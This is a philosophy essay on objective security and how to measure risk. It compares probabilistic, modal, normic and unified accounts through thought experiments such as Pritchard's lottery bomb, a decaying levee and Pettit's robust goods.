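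The original, longer version of Waldron's "Safety and Security", in the *Nebraska Law Review*, has a part on public goods and the distribution of security. Waldron asks there whether the aim should be "the greatest security of the greatest number", and whether the need for sheer survival overrides distributive justice. In the shorter version, he raises two alternatives to maximizing security. One is to guarantee everyone a minimum, as Shue's work on basic rights suggests. The other is to treat security as what Rawls called a primary good and distribute it according to principles of justice, such as equality.

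These principles can conflict. Suppose the council does discover the decay but cannot afford to repair the levee. It could instead dig a channel to divert floodwater onto a hamlet of 50 people who have never been at risk of flooding. The yearly chance of a flood in the town would go back to 1 in 1,000. The hamlet would have a 1 in 50 chance of flooding each year, and a flood there would kill one person in five, so each villager would have a 1 in 250 chance of drowning each year.

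The expected number of deaths would fall from 2 a year to 0.3, with 0.1 in the town and 0.2 in the hamlet. A council that wanted to maximize total security would therefore dig the channel. A council that wanted to equalize security would not, because the risk to the worst-off people would rise from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 250, while most others would become safer.

The answer is more complicated with a guaranteed minimum. Suppose everyone has a right to have their yearly risk from flooding kept to no more than 1 in 10,000. Without the channel, the 2,000 people in the low streets do not have this minimum. With the channel, they have it but the 50 villagers do not. Neither option is then acceptable, and the council has to find the money for a repair.

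Claassen also holds that the state should provide a minimum level of security for everyone, and that people may buy additional protection as long as the private market does not undermine this minimum. But Claassen points out that no state can guarantee that nobody will suffer violence, so each society has to decide through political argument how much insecurity it will accept. Geistfeld, in *The Tort Entitlement to Physical Security as the Distributive Basis*, adds that people need adequate protection against the cumulative threat of physical harm, which a government cannot ensure without coordinating regulation, criminal law and tort law. On that approach, a limit on the risk of flooding would not be enough, because several individually acceptable risks may add up to an unacceptable one.

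Waldron's main objection to maximizing is that it treats one person's sacrifice for others as if the same person made the sacrifice and received the benefit. A driver who wears a seat belt gives up a little freedom for her own safety. But when an airline removes Muslim passengers because someone saw them praying, those passengers lose freedom while other people feel safer. Waldron quotes Nozick's remark that "there is no social entity with a good" for whose sake individuals can make such sacrifices. The channel would involve this kind of sacrifice, because the villagers would bear the danger and the townspeople would get the benefit.

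According to Pintore, Waldron thinks that the concept of security is egalitarian, not maximizing or aggregative. On this reading, the channel might not count as making the area more secure, even though it would greatly reduce the expected number of deaths. That seems to put too much into the concept. If equality were part of what "security" means, putting the people on higher ground in as much danger as the people below them would make the town more secure in one respect. It is clearer to say how safe each person is and then argue about whether the distribution is just. Waldron's own advice about trade-offs is close to this. He recommends thinking of liberty and security as two matrices that show how much each group has and how a policy would change its share.

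### What the town lost

The three ways of understanding security lead to different accounts of the loss in the original example, where nobody discovers the decay and there is no channel.

| | What declined | Who lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual good | Each person's chance of surviving | All 10,000 residents separately, but especially those in the low streets |
| Public good in the economists' sense | The reliability of a levee that protects everyone | All the residents, in equal measure |
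| Communal good | Perhaps nothing, unless the decay resulted from neglect | The residents together, if anyone |

The town could lose so much security without harm only because the levee's failure was a single threat to everyone. Suppose instead that each of the 10,000 residents had a separate heart defect with a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing them each year. The expected number of deaths would still be two a year, but the chance that nobody would die in ten years would be about 1 in 500 million, whereas the decayed levee had an 82 percent chance of lasting that long. A large population can easily come through a serious danger unharmed if the danger is shared, as some risks from AI are, but not if it consists of thousands of independent risks.

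The town plainly lost security. The harder question is whether it lost anything valuable if, looking back, no resident's life went worse.

The economists' definition of a public good does not help to show that a danger causes a loss when no harm occurs. It describes how people share a benefit, but the benefit still goes to individuals. If the danger made each of 10,000 residents' lives go slightly worse, the small losses would add up to a large one. But if Herington is right that objective security adds nothing to a finished life, each resident's loss is zero, and so is the total.

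Communal goods look more promising, because their value is supposed to be more than the sum of what they are worth to each member. But they may still need to make a difference to someone to be valuable. A tolerant society is good for the people who live in it together, and if it became intolerant, some of them would have to live differently. The hidden decay of the levee did not change how the townspeople lived together. Nozick's remark does not rule out communal goods, since his target was the use of some people for the benefit of others. But anyone who thinks the town itself lost something valuable still has to explain how, given that the loss made no difference to the people who lived there.

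A society might also be worse without anyone's life being worse. Daemen told Leiden University (2024) that security has value only when it contributes to well-being, freedom and equality. The levee's decay may affect equality even if the levee never breaks, because it made the difference in risk between the low and higher streets twenty times as large. If it is unjust for some people to live in much greater danger than others, the town became less just, even though nobody drowned.

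However, this would not show that objective security is valuable in itself. If all 10,000 people had lived at the same height and had the same chance of drowning, the decay would have created no inequality, although the expected number of deaths could have been the same. A guaranteed minimum would cover that case. With two expected deaths a year, each resident would have a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, twice the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the council could have found and repaired the decay, all the residents could complain that it had failed to give them the protection it owed them. They could do so without claiming that their lives had gone any worse.

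## How to measure a threat: probability, closeness and normalcy

Herington measures security by probability. By this measure, the town behind the levee became less secure when the yearly chance of a breach rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. Several philosophers have argued that probability is the wrong measure of risk, or only one of several good ones. They think two groups of people can have the same chance of dying even though one group is in greater danger. If they are right, a person's objective security depends on more than the probability of harm.

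These philosophers write about risk rather than security. But a good is secure to the extent that the risk of losing it is low, so an account of risk can also serve as an account of objective security.

### Two bombs with the same odds

In *Risk*, Pritchard challenged the standard view with two imaginary bombs. In each case, an evil scientist has hidden a bomb in a populated area, and nobody can find it in time or interfere with its trigger. The lottery bomb will explode only if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw. There are 13,983,816 possible combinations, so the chance is about 1 in 14 million. The coincidence bomb will explode only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs (about two kilometres), the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen of England spontaneously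 speaks a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulated that the chance of all three happening is also 1 in 14 million.

On the probabilistic account, the risk of an event is simply its probability, so the people near the two bombs are equally secure. This account has real advantages. It gives each risk an exact value, it shows how much greater one risk is than another, and it explains how separate risks add up. (Risk managers often multiply the probability by the badness of the outcome, but that makes no difference here, because both bombs would do the same damage.)

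Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is clearly riskier, and that anyone forced to choose should prefer the coincidence bomb. In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) put the two cases to 105 British people. Of these, 55 preferred the coincidence bomb, 17 preferred the lottery bomb and 33 had no preference. But when asked which bomb was more likely to harm them, meaning which had a higher risk of going off, most said the risk was the same. Even among those who preferred the coincidence bomb, 38 percent gave that answer.

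The stipulated odds are also hard to believe. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 for a football result like the one in the example. If all three events had those odds and were independent, the chance of an explosion would be 1 in 125 billion. People who sense that the coincidence bomb is safer may doubt the figure of 1 in 14 million. They may also find it easier to imagine six numbers coming up than the Queen breaking into Polish, and psychologists have found that people tend to judge easily imagined events more probable.

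The bomb cases alone are therefore a weak reason to give up the probabilistic account. Still, about a third of the respondents judged the lottery bomb riskier just after reading that the odds were equal. They may have been mistaken or noticed something that probability doesn't measure.

### How little would have to change

Pritchard explains that the lottery bomb could easily go off because only a few coloured balls would have to fall differently, whereas a great deal would have to change for the three sporting and royal surprises to occur together.

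Philosophers make this idea more precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A possible world is closer to the actual world the more similar it is to it. On Pritchard's modal account, the risk of an event depends only on the closest world in which it happens, and the closer that world is, the riskier the event. The people near the lottery bomb are therefore less secure than the people near the coincidence bomb.

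In ordinary cases, closeness and probability tend to rise together. Perhaps only a storm unlike any on record could have broken the sound levee, while a wet spring could break the decayed one. If so, a breach came closer as the river washed out the soil, and the modal account also implies that the town lost security.

The main objection to the modal account concerns events that actually happen. No world is more similar to the actual world than itself, so whatever happens must have been at the highest possible risk of happening. Ebert and colleagues give the example of someone about to drill into the wall of a house built in Western Australia in the 1970s. If the wall contains asbestos, then on the modal account the risk that it does is maximal. A judgment that this risk is low can therefore be correct only if the wall is free of asbestos.

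The modal account implies that people who lose something never had any security in it. Carol died in a car accident on her fortieth birthday. On this account, her risk of dying that way on that day was as high as it could be, however carefully she drove and however safe the roads were. But an account of security should allow that well-protected people are sometimes unlucky, just as Bao was badly protected and lucky.

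Pritchard replies that such objections confuse what risk is with how people should judge it when they have limited information, as a court does (*In defence of the modal account of legal risk*, 2022). This helps with the wall, because the person drilling can use the available evidence to estimate how close the danger is. It does not help with Carol, because the problem in her case is the verdict itself, whatever anyone knew at the time. Yang objects more fundamentally that modal accounts of luck and risk ultimately reduce to probability, in which case closeness would not be a rival measure.

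### What would need explaining

Ebert and colleagues propose normalcy as an alternative to closeness. They call an event abnormal if it would need a special explanation, not merely if it is rare. If a car doesn't start when the driver turns the key, there has to be a reason, such as a flat battery. A lottery draw of 14, 6, 32, 20, 12 and 41 is extremely improbable, but it needs no more explanation than any other draw.

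On this "normic" account, the risk of an event depends on the most normal world in which it happens. The lottery bomb could go off in a perfectly normal world, but the coincidence bomb only in a very abnormal one, so the people near the coincidence bomb are more secure, as Pritchard thought. The account also allows for bad luck, because abnormal things do happen. If Carol's accident needed a special explanation, such as a sudden brake failure, her risk was low even though she died.

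Ebert and colleagues treat every judgement of risk as relative to a body of evidence, usually that of the person making the judgement. Nobody in the town knew about the decay. Given what the residents knew, a breach would have needed as much explanation as ever, so their normic risk had not changed. Risk measured this way reflects what they could reasonably believe about their safety, not how safe they were. To measure objective security, we have to change the account by replacing the residents' evidence with the facts about the levee. Given those facts, including the missing soil, a breach after heavy rain needs little further explanation.

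Even with this change, the account is insensitive to differences in probability. Ebert and colleagues show this themselves with a bomb that explodes only if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up. The chance of this is about 1 in 1.1 billion, which makes the large-lottery bomb eighty times less likely to explode than the original lottery bomb. Yet the people near it are no safer on the normic account, because its six numbers would need no more explanation than the original six, or on the modal account, because the balls could fall that way just as easily.

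The same problem arises with Bao's heart. Suppose that once we know about the defect, her sudden death would need no further explanation. Her normic risk would then be the same whether the defect had a 30 percent or a 0.3 percent chance of killing her each year. At 0.3 percent, her chance of reaching forty would have been 97 percent instead of 2.8 percent. A measure of her security that ignores this difference leaves out most of what she would want to know.

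Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, add that both heads and tails have maximal risk on the normic account, because either result of a coin toss would be perfectly normal. They also describe an event that is abnormal but almost certain. If someone bends a stick of uncooked spaghetti from both ends, it breaks into three or more pieces, not two. A person who has broken a hundred sticks knows this will happen again, but the result still calls for an explanation. If normalcy depends on the need for explanation, the risk of the stick breaking this way should be low, which seems absurd.

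Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, answers the point about the coin by extending the scale. The original scale measured only how much explanation an event would need if it happened. The extended one also measures how much explanation would be needed if it didn't happen. Suppose you wake up with the curtains drawn and know nothing about the weather. Neither rain nor dry weather would need explaining, so the risk of rain is at the midpoint of the scale. If you then hear drops on the window and find a soaked umbrella by the door, dry weather would need explaining, and the risk of rain is higher. A coin toss and an explosion of the lottery bomb are also at the midpoint, though Smith thinks that even a middling risk is very high when the outcome is as terrible as the explosion.

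This change does not make the account sensitive to numerical probabilities. It still places both rolling a 6 with a fair die and rolling a 5 or a 6 at the midpoint, although the second outcome is twice as likely as the first.

### Whether small risks add up

Before a long drive, people check the fuel, the oil and the tyres. If each looks fine, they conclude that the risk of anything going wrong is low. Ebert and colleagues call this checklist reasoning. Regulators reason in a similar way when they ignore every risk below some low level. Criminal courts also do this, since they may require separate proof beyond reasonable doubt that a defendant took something, meant to keep it and had no permission.

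Checklist reasoning is valid on the normic account but not on the probabilistic account, because many small probabilities can add up to a large one. On the normic account, if each possible mishap would need a great deal of explanation, so would the occurrence of at least one of them, since that can only come about through one of the mishaps. Ebert and colleagues count this as an advantage of the normic account.

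Normic risk does not add up over time, which is a serious disadvantage in a measure of security. A sound levee with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking each year has a 63 percent chance of breaking at least once in a thousand years. But on the normic account, if a breach would be highly abnormal in every year, the risk of a breach over the whole period is also low. Smith replies that probabilities obviously add up, but that assuming every legitimate kind of risk must do so begs the question. That may be true of risk in general, but anyone deciding whether to found a town behind the levee would want to know that it has a 63 percent chance of breaking in that time.

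Ebert and colleagues are pluralists, who hold that our ordinary notion of risk contains both probability and normalcy, so they do not think normalcy should replace probability. Hirvelä and Paterson object that pluralists still have to explain which notion to use in a given case and how to calculate complex risks that involve both. Under pluralism, the question of whether a town has become less secure could have two correct and opposite answers.

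### Combining proportion and closeness

Hirvelä and Paterson want a single account that makes both the number of dangerous possibilities and their closeness matter. In their unified theory, every possible world receives a score for its similarity to the actual world, with 1 as the highest score. The risk of an event is then

risk = (total score of the worlds in which it happens) ÷ (total score of all the worlds).

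In one of their examples there are only five worlds, with scores of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 3. Suppose one event happens only in the two worlds that score 0.7, and another only in the worlds that score 0.5 and 0.1. If all the worlds are equally likely, each event has a probability of 40 percent, because it happens in two of the five. But the event in the closer worlds has a unified risk of 1.4 ÷ 3, or about 47 percent, compared with 0.6 ÷ 3, or 20 percent, for the event in the more distant worlds.

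This explains why the lottery bomb might be riskier than the coincidence bomb, since it would explode in the same proportion of worlds but closer ones, and why the large-lottery bomb is less risky than the original. The accounts therefore differ about where people are more secure.

| | Lottery or coincidence bomb | Lottery or large-lottery bomb | Coincidence or large-lottery bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
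| Probabilistic | equally secure | large-lottery | large-lottery |
| Modal | coincidence | equally secure | coincidence |
| Normic | coincidence | equally secure | coincidence |
| Unified | coincidence | large-lottery | depends on the scores |

Smith's reply to the unified theory starts from the entry at the bottom right. In a fair lottery, exactly one result will come up, and all the results are equally risky. Unified risks add up to 1, as probabilities do, so each of *n* equally risky results must have a unified risk of 1/*n*, which is also its probability. The closeness of the lottery results therefore makes no difference to the risk of the lottery bomb, which remains about 1 in 14 million. The theory ranks the coincidence bomb lower only because the worlds in which it explodes are distant.

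If this distance reduces the risk of the coincidence bomb to 1 in 200 million, then the large-lottery bomb, at 1 in 1.1 billion, is safer, even though its balls could still fall the wrong way just as easily. But Pritchard judged that the size of the lottery does not matter. Smith concludes that anyone who rejects the probabilistic account because of such cases should also reject the unified theory, and that anyone who is not persuaded by them has no reason to give up the probabilistic account.

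Hirvelä and Paterson anticipated the charge that their unified theory is just a version of the probabilistic one. They answer that their theory also requires closer worlds to count for more, and that closeness is not a matter of probability. This distinguishes the two theories, but it also makes the unified theory difficult to use for measuring security, because the risk depends partly on what happens later. They accept that if the three unlikely events do occur in the actual world, the coincidence bomb turns out to have been riskier than the lottery bomb.

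Imagine that Bao had a twin with an identical heart who died at thirty-one. Because Bao lived, worlds in which she survives resemble the actual world more closely and get higher scores. Because her twin died, worlds in which the twin survives get lower scores. Bao would therefore have been more secure than her twin at thirty, even though their hearts and circumstances were the same at the time. Any loss of security would look smaller merely because no harm followed. Probability, as Herington understands it, depends only on the state of the world at the time, so it seems the better measure of how well something is protected, provided that such probabilities exist.

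### Which risks people have a right against

Normalcy may better explain which risks people are allowed to impose on others. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) considers a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping victim. The gun does not fire, and the victim never finds out. Smith stipulates that the victim suffers no harm, but thinks the man has violated the victim's rights.

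If people had a right against any risk at all, their neighbours could not make toast without infringing it, because a toaster might start a fatal fire. Limiting the right to risks above some threshold, such as 1 in 500,000, would allow toast, but it would also leave out some threats that justify force. Suppose there is one bullet in a pile of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, and a man picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping person's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing the sleeper is only 1 in 600,000. Bystanders could still use force to stop the man, and the state could punish him afterwards, although nobody may break a neighbour's fingers to stop him making toast.

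The philosopher David McCarthy suggested that the difference lies in intention, since the man with the revolver means to impose a risk. Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken and who pulls the trigger because someone offers him toast for doing it. This man intends only to get the toast, not to impose a risk, but his act is hardly better than the first man's.

Smith's own solution is that we have a right that others not act in ways that could harm us even if nothing sufficiently abnormal happens. The bullet has to be in some chamber, so its being in the one behind the barrel would need no special explanation. But if a neighbour's toast led to a death, we would ask whether the wiring was faulty, why the fire spread and why nobody raised the alarm. Smith suggests that this difference matters because a person whose action can do harm only with the help of such independent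 factors is not fully responsible for the result.

In a harder case, which Smith takes from McCarthy, someone wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. Dumping it in a pond would give one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. Dumping it in a river would give each of a million people downstream a 1 in a million chance, and if these risks are independent, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one person would be harmed. If a risk must exceed 1 in 500,000 to infringe a person's rights, dumping the chemical in the river would infringe nobody's rights, although it is far more likely to hurt someone than dumping it in the pond.

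Smith's answer depends on how people could come to be harmed. If people downstream use the water and their exposure simply varies, harm to any of them would be normal, so dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million people's rights. But if the river is on private land behind a high fence, and anyone harmed must have trespassed, Smith accepts that dumping the chemical there could be morally better than dumping it in the pond, even if the chance that someone is harmed is still 63 percent.

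This is at least arguable as an account of rights, because trespassers share responsibility for what happens to them. But it would not work as a measure of security, since a population is not secure from poisoning if one of its members will probably be poisoned. The two purposes seem to need different measures. In a related proposal about decisions, Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* defends using normalcy to determine which possibilities a person may ignore and an expected-utility framework for the decision itself.

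The right Smith describes would explain why Adam could complain about Beth's drunk driving without having to show that it made his life worse. It would not give Bao a complaint, because nobody imposed her heart defect on her.

### Which group a person belongs to

Probability remains the best measure of how well something is protected, but it is not obvious what makes a statement about one person's objective probability true. The simplest answer is a frequency. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, illustrates this with dog walking. If people in a country walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year and cause 365 serious accidents, the chance of causing one during an hour's walk is 1 in a million.

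That figure is for dog walkers in general, but the owner of a pit bull wants to know about pit bulls, and perhaps about old, well-trained ones on quiet streets. Each description puts the walk in a different group, or reference class, which may have its own accident rate. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

Bao's case has the same problem. Suppose half the people with her defect smoke, and the defect kills 40 percent of the smokers and 20 percent of the others in a year. The overall rate is 30 percent, but Bao doesn't smoke. If her risk is 20 percent a year, her chance of reaching forty is about 11 percent, compared with 2.8 percent at the overall rate. Among non-smokers who swim, the rate might be different again. If we keep adding facts about her, we eventually reach a class that contains only Bao, and its death rate is zero because she doesn't die of the defect.

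Burri argues that moral principles should not rely on exact risks for individuals, partly because these risks are so often indeterminate. If so, there may be no exact answer to how secure Bao was. We can still rank Carol's security above Bao's without a number for either, because people with the defect die sooner than people with healthy hearts in every class large enough to be informative, whether they smoke, swim or do neither.

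### When the future is already settled

Frequencies have the advantage that they can exist even if every event is determined in advance. About half of all coin tosses would land heads even if the force of each toss fixed the result. But frequencies describe groups, and Herington's definition is about one person's chance. He concedes that in a deterministic world this chance is always zero or one.

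This is a problem for the defender of objective security. The figure of 30 percent seems to be about people like Bao, and adding enough detail to make the description about Bao alone may leave no risk. Some processes, such as radioactive decay, appear to be spontaneous. If an atom's decay would trigger a bomb, the people nearby may face a real chance of death that no further fact about the present would remove. It is much less clear whether hearts and levees are like this.

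Rowe uses two cases to argue that a risk cannot itself be a harm on any understanding of probability. In one, Russian Roulette Aggressor, Beth loads a six-shooter with what she reasonably believes is a live bullet, aims at Adam, who hasn't noticed her, and pulls the trigger. She thinks there is a 1 in 6 chance of killing him, but the bullet is a blank. Her act is still wrong, but the risk exists only in her mind, and Rowe argues that her belief cannot set back Adam's interests.

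In Deadly Bingo, the danger exists outside anyone's mind. Beth has a machine with twenty numbered balls, and it will fire a loaded gun at Adam if it draws ball 13. Rowe asks when the risk could start to harm him. There is no risk before she switches the machine on, and none once a ball comes out, because Adam is then either shot or safe. So any harm from the risk itself would have to occur while the balls are tumbling.

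Now suppose that a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work, foresees that ball 13 will not come out. Adam also has a guardian who cares only about his interests and knows of the prediction. Rowe argues that the guardian would pay nothing to remove the risk, because the machine is no more dangerous to Adam than an empty gun. If the risk itself harmed Adam, a rational guardian would want to remove it. (Rowe assumes that there can be objective chances in a deterministic world, so the prediction does not by itself make the risk disappear.)

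Stefánsson rejects that assumption about the case. Following the philosopher Richard Bradley, Stefánsson understands the objective probability of an event as how confident an ideal reasoner would be that it will happen, given all the relevant information anyone could have. This probability does not depend on what Beth or anyone else thinks. Stefánsson compares it to temperature, which can make it unsafe to go for a run whether or not the runner knows how hot it is. Similarly, a risk nobody knows about could set back a person's interest in safety.

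On this understanding, if a perfect predictor is possible, the ideal reasoner would also know that ball 13 will not come out, so the objective probability that the machine will shoot Adam is zero. The guardian has no reason to pay, but only because there is no risk to remove, so the case cannot show that objective risks are harmless. If perfect prediction is impossible, Adam may face a real risk, and Rowe gives no reason for the guardian to refuse to pay.

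This is a good reply to Rowe's argument, but it concedes a great deal. By definition, a pure risk never leads to harm. If a perfect predictor is possible in every case, the ideal reasoner would foresee that no harm would occur, so the probability of harm in every apparent pure risk would be zero. Stefánsson could still maintain that a pure risk would be a harm if one existed, but there would be no examples. Beth's machine would not have put Adam in danger, and Bao would have been as secure as Carol.

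Stefánsson thinks the view holds whether or not the world is deterministic. It could hold in a deterministic world if even an ideal reasoner could not learn everything that determines the future. The probability of ball 13 could then be 1 in 20, even though the movements of the balls already fixed the result. But Adam's security would then depend on the limits of what a reasoner could know. Someone who defends this answer has to explain why those limits should matter to Adam's interests when the gun was never going to fire.

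Closeness is another way to describe what is wrong with Adam's position. Even in a fully determined machine, ball 13 might have come out if Beth had pressed the button a little harder. His survival was therefore fragile, which it would not have been with an empty gun. But this compares the actual situation with slightly different ones. It does not measure what could still have happened in the actual situation. Herington calls this kind of safety across slightly different situations robustness, and distinguishes it from security. The political philosopher Philip Pettit has used robustness to explain the value of goods such as friendship. In a deterministic world, robustness may be the only thing Adam lacked, and the guardian would have a reason to pay for it only if it is worth having even when nothing goes wrong.

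## Goods that exist only when they are protected

For some goods, robustness seems worth having even when nothing goes wrong. If someone is loyal to you only because you are rich, you arguably don't have a real friend, even if you stay rich until you die. Such cases suggest another argument for the value of objective security. Perhaps some of the things that make a life go well consist partly in being protected, so that a threat removes them at once, even if no harm follows.

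### Enjoying something as a right

Shue developed a version of this idea in *Basic Rights* (1980). On his analysis, someone who has a moral right can justifiably demand that society guarantee her actual enjoyment of something, such as food or freedom from assault, against standard threats. Shue calls that thing the substance of the right. The guarantee has to cover only threats that people can predict and do something about, not every imaginable danger.

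The chapter *Security and Subsistence* begins with physical security, which Shue understands as a right not to be subjected to murder, torture, mayhem, rape or assault. Suppose nobody has attacked anyone in a remote village for twenty years, and the police would come at once if somebody did. Then the police chief secretly decides to ignore all calls from the village. The villagers still have the substance of the right, since they are unhurt, but on Shue's analysis they stop enjoying it as a right when the chief makes that decision, even if no attack ever comes and they never learn of the decision.

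Shue also thought that people can enjoy a right only if they enjoy every basic right, including a right to subsistence, which includes adequate food and clean water. Losing one basic guarantee would then mean losing all their rights. The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected that people could enjoy a right not to be tortured in a society that let the hungry starve. One possible reply is that a starving man might submit to torture in exchange for food, so his guarantee against torture is weaker than it looks. That seems right about the starving man, but it hardly shows that his well-fed neighbour has no protection against torture. Yonehara's *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?* (2021) reports that some critics, including the philosopher Thomas Pogge, deny that any right is basic in Shue's sense.

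Even if Shue is correct, it doesn't follow that the villagers' lives went worse after the first of March, because his analysis is about what people can demand. Reeves argues in *Standard Threats* (2015) that human rights protect people mainly against having risks imposed on them, not against harm as such. On that view, the police chief may have violated the villagers' rights without making anyone worse off.

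### Rich goods and thin goods

*The robust demands of the good* (Pettit, 2015) distinguishes thin goods from rich goods. A thin good, such as care, is a benefit that one person gives another in the actual circumstances. A rich good, such as love, exists only if the person would also give the thin good in a range of other circumstances. Likewise, friendship requires favour across a range of circumstances, honesty requires truth-telling, and respect requires restraint.

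Adams (2023), in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*, explains that the range of circumstances matters because of the disposition behind the behaviour. Friends build each other's interests into how they make decisions, so they don't have to decide each time whether to be kind. This makes their kindness more reliable, but Pettit denies that friendship is valuable only because it increases the expected number of favours.

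Southwood, in *Democracy as a Modally Demanding Value*, stresses that such goods have limits. They have to survive some changes but not others.

| Rich good | Thin good | A change it must survive | A change it need not survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | Concern, loyalty and company | You lose your money | You become a serial killer |
| Honesty | Telling the truth | A lie would pay | A murderer asks where his victim is |
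| Freedom | Not being coerced | Your master becomes less kind | Powerful aliens arrive |

The last row draws on Pettit's example of a slave with a kind master. In Southwood's version, the master helps educate the slave's children and sends him vintage champagne every birthday. The man is still a slave, because his master could choose to treat him brutally.

Southwood argues that democracy has the same structure. In the imaginary country of Monarcho, an absolute monarch prefers his harem to politics and leaves the government to his brothers, who admire Thomas Paine and Mill. They hold elections, and the will of the people determines what the state does. But the monarch could end this with one call to the army and the secret police. Southwood concludes that the people of Monarcho govern themselves but do not rule themselves, so they lack democracy, which requires self-rule. If a constitutional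 monarch acquired such powers by secret decree, democracy would end immediately, even if he never used them and elections went on as before.

It is less clear why these rich goods are valuable. According to *Restating the claims*, Pettit's book does not address that question. Andrić objects in *Consequentialism and Robust Goods* (2019) that Pettit's theory implies very implausible judgements of value. Someone could reject the theory, though, and still think that a fair-weather friend is not a friend.

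Southwood's test is to suppose we know that the thin good will never fail. A slave who knows that his master will never interfere with him can still want to be free, and a parent who knows that her daughter will never have anything to gain by lying can still want her to be honest. Southwood suggests that people care about their status, character and the quality of their relationships, as well as what actually happens to them.

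### From friendship to security

Someone could use these examples to argue that Bao was worse off than Carol.

1. Some parts of a good life, such as friendship and freedom, exist only if a thin good is robust across a range of circumstances.
2. If a thin good is under threat, it is not robust across that range.
3. A threat therefore removes the rich good at once, even if nobody notices the threat and it comes to nothing.
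4. Staying alive and unhurt is a thin good of this kind, and being secure is the corresponding rich good.
5. An unnoticed threat to a person's life therefore makes her life go worse, even if it never harms her.

One of Herington's two objections to arguments of this kind rests on his distinction between security, which depends on the possible futures of the world as it is, and robustness, which depends on what would happen if the present were different. In his example, a rich person has a friend who cares about them only for their money. If the rich person is very unlikely to lose the money, the friend's care is secure but not robust.

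Suppose Elena has spread her fortune so widely that she has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it in the next ten years. Felix would abandon her if she lost it, and for no other reason. Leaving aside death and other accidents, she has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping his care for the whole ten years. But if she were poor today, Felix would not care about her, so he isn't her friend.

Conversely, care can be robust without being secure. Grace has a friend, Hugo, who would care about her whether she was rich, poor, ill or disgraced. But Hugo has a disease that gives him a 70 percent chance of dying this year. Grace will probably lose his care soon, but he is no less a true friend to her now because his life is at risk.

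Southwood gives a political example in which security and robustness change in opposite directions. A peaceful country, Pacifistia, has several aggressive neighbours. The worst, Fascistia, would probably conquer it and govern it directly. A milder one, Pugnatia, invades Pacifistia first for its uranium, but lets the Pacifistians go on electing their own governments as long as they don't interfere with its plans. Suppose Pacifistia had a 60 percent chance of losing its self-government before the invasion and has a 10 percent chance afterwards. The occupation has made self-government more secure, but it has ended self-rule, because the Pacifistians now govern themselves only by Pugnatia's permission.

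| | Thin good | Chance of keeping it | Robust in the relevant way? | Rich good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | Felix's care | 99.9% over ten years | no | no friendship |
| Grace | Hugo's care | 30% over one year | yes | friendship |
| Pacifistia before the invasion | Self-government | 40% | yes | self-rule |
| Pacifistia under Pugnatia | Self-government | 90% | no | no self-rule |

A high probability of losing a thin good is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for lacking the rich one. This undermines the claim that a threat to a thin good always makes it less robust.

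Herington concedes that this objection depends on how he defines security. Someone could instead define it as robustness, measured by how much the world would have to change before a person lost the good. This definition would resemble the modal account of risk, which also appeals to closeness. But his other objection, that Pettit's rich goods require robustness only against particular changes, would still apply. For someone to love you, their care must survive changes in how they are disposed towards you, but it need not survive a plane crash. On Herington's reading, Pettit values these goods because they protect people from the arbitrary will of others. If so, they support only the claim that securing certain goods in certain respects is valuable, which is much weaker than the claim the argument needs.

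### Whether probability can measure protection

Pettit had already debated a similar distinction with the philosophers Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson. In Pettit's republican theory of freedom, a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with her arbitrarily, even if they never use it. Critics reply that nobody could then be free. *Being Free, Feeling Free* illustrates this objection with rogue police officers, muggers and enraged spouses, who could interfere with people even under the rule of law. In "Freedom from Fear" (2007), Goodin and Jackson proposed instead that people are unfree in proportion to how likely others are to interfere with them. Freedom then becomes a kind of objective security, with non-interference as the good.

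Pettit replied in "Freedom and Probability" (2008) that freedom requires interference to be robustly absent, not merely improbable. Suppose a kind master has a 1 in 1,000 chance of assaulting his slave each year, while a free woman in a rough district has a 1 in 100 chance each year of being assaulted by someone. If assault is the only interference either is likely to suffer, the slave is freer by Goodin and Jackson's measure. Pettit has also pointed out that if a low probability were enough, a slave could make himself free by flattering his master.

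It seems wrong to call a slave free even if his risk is low. A defender of probability could rightly object that a real slave's risk is seldom so low, because kind masters die, fall into debt and sell their slaves, but the example needs only one slave whose risk is low. Southwood also answers the charge that robust freedom is impossible. He argues that freedom needs to survive only a limited range of changes, whereas Goodin and Jackson appear to assume that it must survive every possible change.

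Someone then has to say which changes belong in the range. Southwood thinks that anyone who understands a value already knows roughly which changes matter, just as anyone who understands friendship knows that it should survive a loss of looks. This is plausible for friendship but less helpful for freedom, because a reasonable person could count a mugger either as a threat to freedom or as an ordinary danger of city life.

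Pettit seems to have the stronger argument about freedom, but it does not carry over to security. The slave is less free than the woman in the rough district, yet he is physically more secure, because he is much less likely to be hurt. The philosopher Gerald Gaus offers a contrasting case, in which a general could launch a missile at any time. Gaus thinks the general's power clearly makes everyone else less secure, but finds it counterintuitive to say that it makes them less free. If people can lose either freedom or security without losing the other, the value of robust freedom is not evidence that a low probability of harm is valuable in itself.

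### Safety that depends on other people's care

Adams argues that security itself is a rich good. Adapting a proposal by the philosopher Seth Lazar, Adams takes the thin good to be the absence of wrongful harm. People have the rich good when others, because they are disposed to take care, avoid wrongfully harming them and would also avoid it in a suitable range of other circumstances. Tenants whose landlord lets the smoke detectors fail are insecure even if there is never a fire.

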